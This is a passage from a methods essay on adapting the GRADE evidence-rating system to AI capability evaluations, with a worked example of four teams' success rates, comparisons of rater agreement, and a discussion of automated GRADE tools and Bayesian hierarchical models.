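A GRADE reviewer might take off only one level. In Guyatt and colleagues' flow chart, reviewers deduct nothing if most studies are on one side of the threshold, as three of these four are. The chart leads towards a deduction if a "substantial proportion" are on opposite sides, but it has no figure for that proportion. One team in four, with nearly a third of the tasks, could fit either description. The limit of a quarter is meant to settle such cases.

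Now suppose team D used stronger elicitation, with a better scaffold that it had tuned on separate tasks. The rater had listed elicitation in advance as a possible reason for higher scores. Team D's success rate is 17 points above the combined rate of the other three teams. Chance would produce a gap this large about once in 500 times. The comparison would be stronger if one team had run both set-ups on the same tasks, but the rater accepts the explanation because stronger elicitation is known to raise scores.

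| What the claim is about | Evidence | Estimate and interval | Levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average result, with the gap unexplained | All four teams | 18.2% (13.6% to 23.8%) | Two |
| Typical performance with ordinary elicitation | Teams A, B and C | 12.7% (8.3% to 18.9%) | None |
| What the model can do | Team D | 30% (20.5% to 41.5%) | None, but the developer's claim is false if the result is sound |

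For typical performance, the three remaining teams agree closely, and their combined interval lies below 20%. For what the model can do, the estimate contradicts the developer's claim, so the rater instead rates the claim that the model can solve more than 20% of the tasks. Team D's interval just excludes 20%, so the rater does not lower that claim's rating for imprecision. The other teams' lower scores do not count against the claim, because those teams tried less hard to elicit the ability.

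Knowing about the elicitation, we can therefore replace one doubtful claim with two clearer ones that reach opposite conclusions. The overall average of 18.2% is a poor basis for either claim.

### Counting each problem once

A random-effects interval is wider when studies disagree. If a rater uses that interval to judge imprecision and then also rates down for inconsistency, the same disagreement can lower the rating by two levels.

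The trials of pain relief after knee surgery show how this happens in medicine. The random-effects interval for the average reduction in pain runs from 8.7 to 19.6 mm. Because this interval includes the minimal important difference of 10 mm, the claim of an important reduction would lose a level for imprecision, in addition to the one that Guyatt and colleagues take off for inconsistency. Recalculating the average from the published results without allowing for real differences between the trials gives an interval of about 11 to 13 mm. This excludes 10 mm, so there would have been no deduction for imprecision without the disagreement between the trials.

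The same thing happens in the example if the developer claims "fewer than 25%" and nothing explains team D's result. The interval that accounts only for chance has an upper limit of 23.8%, so there are enough tasks to exclude 25%. The random-effects interval runs from about 8% to 27% and includes 25% only because the teams disagree. Using that interval to judge imprecision would lower the rating two levels for the same disagreement, so the procedure lowers it only one level, for inconsistency.

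With the original threshold of 20%, both deductions are justified because each problem would remain if the other were solved. Even if every team had found a rate of 18.2%, 220 tasks would be too few to rule out 20%. Even if each team had tested unlimited tasks, the estimated spread suggests that about a third of such teams would find a true rate above 20%.

The rule is therefore to count chance variation under imprecision and unexplained differences between evaluations under inconsistency. Variation from prompts and graders can fall under either heading. If each team measured how much its score varied with the prompt, the intervals from step 4 include that variance, and the random-effects model subtracts it before estimating the differences between teams. If each team used only one prompt, the prompt's effect is part of the difference between teams and counts only under inconsistency.

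Medical researchers have published other ways to avoid counting disagreement twice. Murad and colleagues, for example, tested a single rating for both imprecision and inconsistency, based on the prediction interval. It would be hard to use here because a prediction interval from four evaluations would run from 0% to about 47%.

*CINeMA* (Confidence in Network Meta-Analysis) has fixed rules for studies that compare several treatments at once. Raters choose a range of effects too small to matter and check how far the confidence interval extends beyond it. To rate heterogeneity, they check whether the prediction interval leads to the same conclusion as the confidence interval. Disagreement between studies therefore matters only if it changes the conclusion, and step 7 uses the same idea.

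### Where the rating starts

*Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published attempt to apply GRADE to AI benchmarks. It reviews 2,289 studies on routing, the methods that choose which part of a model, which of several models or which agent should handle an input, and rates their main findings under all five GRADE headings. The table gives some of the ratings.

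| Finding | Main concerns | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Most routers choose one option outright and do not blend several | Indirectness | Moderate |
| Two ways of delegating work to agents are growing fastest | Imprecision (two levels), with only two papers on each in the earlier year | Low |
| Inside a model, blending methods more often report better quality and less often report lower computing costs | Risk of bias, indirectness | Low |
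| The same contrast holds for choosing between whole models | Risk of bias, indirectness, imprecision | Very low |
| Across all methods, those that more often report better quality less often report lower computing costs | Risk of bias, inconsistency, selective reporting | Very low |

Mai and colleagues judge imprecision partly by whether a difference remains statistically significant after correcting for testing many differences. They cite inconsistency for the last finding because the correlation across methods was −0.54 for all the studies together but only −0.13 for those with a named journal or conference. The studies used different benchmarks and baselines, so Mai and colleagues could not pool effect sizes and instead counted how many studies reported an improvement.

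The review gives two different starting levels for comparative claims. In the methods section, they start at low because they are observational and each study chose its own baseline. In the caption of the ratings table, everything starts at high and loses one level for each serious concern. The ratings fit the caption better. The finding about blending methods inside a model has at least two concerns and is rated low, two levels below high. If it had started at low, even one deduction would have made it very low.

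The choice matters because every comparative claim in the review ended at low or very low. If all such claims start at low, they can only stay there or drop to very low, so one serious concern has the same effect as four. The ratings are still informative about the field, in which 38% of the comparisons had a high risk of bias and only 25% of reports gave repeated runs, seeds or intervals. But the listed concerns are more useful to someone deciding which of two claims to trust. They show, for example, that the evidence on choosing between whole models is also imprecise.

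Raters can preserve this information by publishing how many levels they took off, even after the rating reaches "very low". They also need a starting level that depends on how the evidence was produced, as it does in medicine. The table lists proposed starting levels for AI evaluations, which extend GRADE.

| Evidence | Starting level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A success rate on tasks the model could not solve by other means, such as finding the answers online | High | Success shows the ability without a comparison group |
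| Two models that one evaluator tests on the same items | High | Neither model gets easier items |
| Scores for two models from separate reports | Low | The reports may differ in items, settings and effort |
| A model's effect on people, without a control group | Low | Nobody knows how the people would have done alone |

Under this scheme, the comparative claims in the routing review would start at low, as they do in its methods section, because they compare studies that chose their own baselines. A single study that tested two routers on the same questions would start at high. The four evaluations in the worked example would also start at high if the teams had checked for leaked answers.

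### Do rules make raters agree?

*The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence that GRADE improves agreement. After two training exercises, 25 raters judged the evidence on 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. Reliability between two raters, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.31 to 0.66 among students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among members of the GRADE Working Group. Some of the gain may have come from looking at the same evidence twice. Having pairs of raters agree on a joint rating did not improve reliability, but using three or four independent raters did.

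Other researchers found less agreement. In *Applying the GRADE tool in systematic reviews*, two reviewers rated 51 outcomes from one review. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44 for the overall rating, 0.84 for inconsistency and 0.18 for imprecision. In *From the Trenches*, Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012) extended a similar test to three reviews and found poor to moderate agreement.

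The low figure for imprecision is surprising because imprecision is the more mathematical of the two ratings, but raters who have not agreed on a threshold can read the same interval differently. Guyatt and colleagues acknowledge that GRADE users have also found it hard to choose between one level and two. Steps 1 and 6 address both problems by fixing the threshold and the rule for a second level.

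SAQAT, a semi-automated tool based on GRADE, uses fixed rules to convert a rater's checklist answers into a probability for each GRADE level. *The Use of Bayesian Networks to Assess the Quality of Evidence* (Llewellyn, Whittington and colleagues, 2015) describes a test in which two researchers independently applied the tool to 28 meta-analyses. Their agreement, measured by a kappa that counts larger disagreements more heavily, was 0.79 for the overall rating, 0.78 for inconsistency and 1, or perfect agreement, for imprecision.

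When one researcher used the tool on 15 other reviews and an experienced GRADE rater judged them in the usual way, the kappa between their ratings was only 0.11. It rose to 0.35 after Llewellyn and colleagues adjusted the tool, but they measured the improvement on the same 15 reviews that had prompted the adjustment. The remaining disagreements about inconsistency were mostly over whether differences between studies were large enough to matter to patients. Two people who follow the same rules can therefore agree with each other almost perfectly and still differ from an expert. A team that adopts the procedure for AI evaluations should test whether its raters agree with each other and whether they agree with an expert.

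SAQAT also gave lower ratings than the expert because it added up small doubts. GRADE raters usually ignore a concern that is too small for a deduction, even when there are several such concerns. Suppose there is a 40% chance that each of three headings deserves a deduction. A GRADE rater might make no deductions, but if the three are independent, the chance that at least one is deserved is 78%. Recording close decisions, as in step 8, lets readers see when this has happened.

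Fixed rules can also fail to produce agreement when the evidence is complicated. In *Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development, and Evaluation and Confidence in Network Meta-Analysis* (Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025), 13 assessors rated four outcomes with GRADE and CINeMA. Agreement on a scale similar to kappa ranged from 0.49 to 0.70 with GRADE. With CINeMA it reached 0.73 for one outcome but was only 0.02 for the largest and most complex set of treatments. The median time per outcome ranged from two and a half to eight hours.

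Nobody has published a comparable test for AI evaluations. Mai and colleagues come closest. Their risk-of-bias tool uses fixed algorithms to turn answers to set questions into ratings. In a pilot on 48 reports, two independent appraisals gave the same overall rating 77% of the time (kappa 0.66). About their certainty ratings, they state only that the authors confirmed them.

### Rules that software applies

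If the rules are fixed, software can apply them. *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) describes URSE, a tool that rates evidence with an adapted version of GRADE. On 115 Cochrane reviews, URSE gave the same rating as human evaluators 63.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44. Those two figures imply that they would have agreed on about 34% of the reviews by chance alone.

URSE was much more accurate on the separate parts of the assessment. Its accuracy was 97% for imprecision, which it rated using the number of participants, and 90% for heterogeneity, which it rated using I². But under current GRADE guidance, neither the number of participants nor I² determines the rating. The paper concludes that full automation is not appropriate, because GRADE depends on judgment and on the context of the evidence.

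The GRADE Working Group is building a tool called GRADErater. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) says the tool will apply decision rules for every GRADE heading, based on official guidance, with a human overseeing the result. A first version is online, but the developers are still evaluating its rules and interface, and will then seek the Working Group's formal approval. GRADErater is designed for evidence about the effects of treatments, so it would need new rules for success rates and elicitation before it could rate AI evaluations.

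Software also can't supply a threshold that nobody has set. *GRADE Meets AI* (Guyatt, 2026) lists what people must still specify, including the question, the minimal important difference for each outcome, the statistical model, and the subgroups with their predicted directions. Most of these belong to step 1 of the procedure above. For AI evaluations, a program could carry out steps 4, 6 and 7 from the published counts, but a person would still have to decide what the claim is and whether elicitation explains a gap.

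### Reporting a probability instead

The main alternative is to calculate the probability that the claim is true. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has published a method and software that make this possible. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) use a hierarchical Bayesian model. For a set of evaluations, a simple version is

successesⱼ ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ)

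log(pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ)) ~ N(μ, σ²)

Here evaluation j has nⱼ items and a true success rate pⱼ. The second line lets true rates differ between evaluations, as the random-effects model does, but on the log-odds scale, which keeps every rate between 0% and 100%. The analyst also chooses priors, which describe the values of μ and σ they consider plausible before seeing the results. A computer then generates thousands of values that are consistent with both the priors and the results. The share of these values below 20% is the probability that the claim holds.

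The model estimates all the evaluations together, so each influences the others. An estimate based on ten tasks moves closer to the overall average than one based on a thousand, which stays close to the team's own score. Luettgau and colleagues recommend this method especially for evaluations with fewer than about 20 results, which are common because a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* page reports that the method also handled GAIA, a test on which models always solved some tasks and never solved others.

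A probability avoids the sudden changes that thresholds cause. Luettgau and colleagues give the example of a 25% danger threshold, where few people would call a score of 24.9% harmless and one of 25.1% risky. Rating levels have the same problem. If Team D's model had solved 20 tasks instead of 21, the Wilson interval would have started at 19.3%, and the claim that the model can solve more than 20% would have lost a level. With a prior that treats every success rate as equally likely, the probability of that claim would fall only from 98% to 96%.

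A simple calculation with that prior gives a 73% chance that the average true rate across all four teams is below 20%, assuming the teams share one rate. For a fifth, similar team, the chance of a true rate below 20% falls to roughly 60%, because the disagreement between the teams matters more. A rating of "low" gives less information than either number about how the evidence bears on the claim.

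But the probability depends on the prior. Suppose an analyst's earlier evidence about similar models was equivalent to 50 tasks with 5 successes. Adding it raises the probability from 73% to 91%. With 15 successes instead of 5, the earlier evidence lowers the probability to 42%. Luettgau and colleagues reply that analysts state their priors openly, so others can criticise them. They recommend using mild priors and checking that they imply sensible results. That is a good answer when analysts agree about what earlier models could do. A developer and a critic of its new model may disagree about this, in which case they should report the result under both priors.

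Analysts can reintroduce cut-offs when they interpret the output. Luettgau and colleagues consider two models equivalent if the narrower of their 95% intervals lies entirely within the wider one. By this rule, a model that solved 2 of 4 tasks, with an interval from about 15% to 85%, would count as equivalent to the model that team D tested, but only because its result is too imprecise to show a difference. Analysts can avoid this problem by reporting the probability that the two success rates differ by less than a stated amount.

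The probabilities also do not account for anything outside the model. If all four teams had used a grader that missed half of the successes, the calculation would still give 73%. GRADE has headings for such problems, but they are hard to turn into numbers. Stewart, Higgins and colleagues (2015), in *The Use of Bayesian Networks to Assess the Quality of Evidence*, call the probabilities they assigned to SAQAT's checklist answers "reasonably arbitrary". *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* proposes calculating a ceiling on how far each piece of evidence can change a reader's belief in a system's safety, but so far does this only for benchmarks that find no harm, not for other evidence such as studies of how much a model helps people.

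GRADE levels should not be read as rough probabilities either. The same is true of the evidence levels in *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for rating AI agents. It scores how well an agent achieves each capability and separately records the strength of the evidence for that score. The evidence levels rank checks by strength but do not give the probability that a score is right.

For AI evaluations, the two approaches work best together. An evaluator can report the probability instead of deducting for imprecision and inconsistency, and use levels for risk of bias, indirectness and publication bias. Applying all five deductions to a claim and then discounting it again because its probability is only 73% would count the same uncertainty twice. It isn't yet clear which format people use better. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a statistical tool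 for AI evaluations, raises the possibility that users would ignore uncertainty even if the statistics were sound, but includes no user study to test this.

### Arbitrary cut-offs

Several choices in the procedure could reasonably have been different. If the limit in step 7 were a third instead of a quarter, team D's 32% of the tasks would fall below it, and the developer's original claim would lose one level instead of two. With Clopper-Pearson intervals instead of Wilson's, the lower end of team D's interval would be 19.6%, and the claim about what the model can do would lose a level. No experiment shows that 95% is the right confidence level for a decision about dangerous tasks.

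Medicine has the same problem. *Comparison of bioactive material failure rates in vital pulp treatment*, a dental review that used CINeMA, based its ratings of imprecision and heterogeneity on an odds ratio of 1.2 and described the choice as arbitrary. According to Stewart and colleagues, critics of GRADE also object that it doesn't adequately account for links between its headings.

The defence of GRADE is that raters have to state their judgments. Stewart and colleagues count this transparency among its main advantages. A rater who decides by intuition that 220 tasks are too few also uses a cut-off, but nobody else can see it or check whether the rater used the same one for the previous model. If a published cut-off is wrong, readers can replace it and recalculate the rating.

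This defence works only if evaluators publish the counts readers need and choose the cut-offs before seeing the results. It also doesn't show that any particular cut-off is right. Reporting probabilities would still require a cut-off, because a developer has to decide how likely it must be that a model is safe before releasing it.

Raters can at least show which deductions depend on a narrow margin. Eachempati and Guyatt treat certainty as a continuum that the four levels divide up. For the developer's original claim, with the gap unexplained, the written record could read:

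- Imprecision, one level: 40 successes in 220 tasks give an interval up to 23.8%, past the threshold of 20%. Not a close decision.
- Inconsistency, one level: team D found 30% and the other teams 10% to 15%, with no known reason. A close decision, because team D had 32% of the tasks and the limit is 25%.
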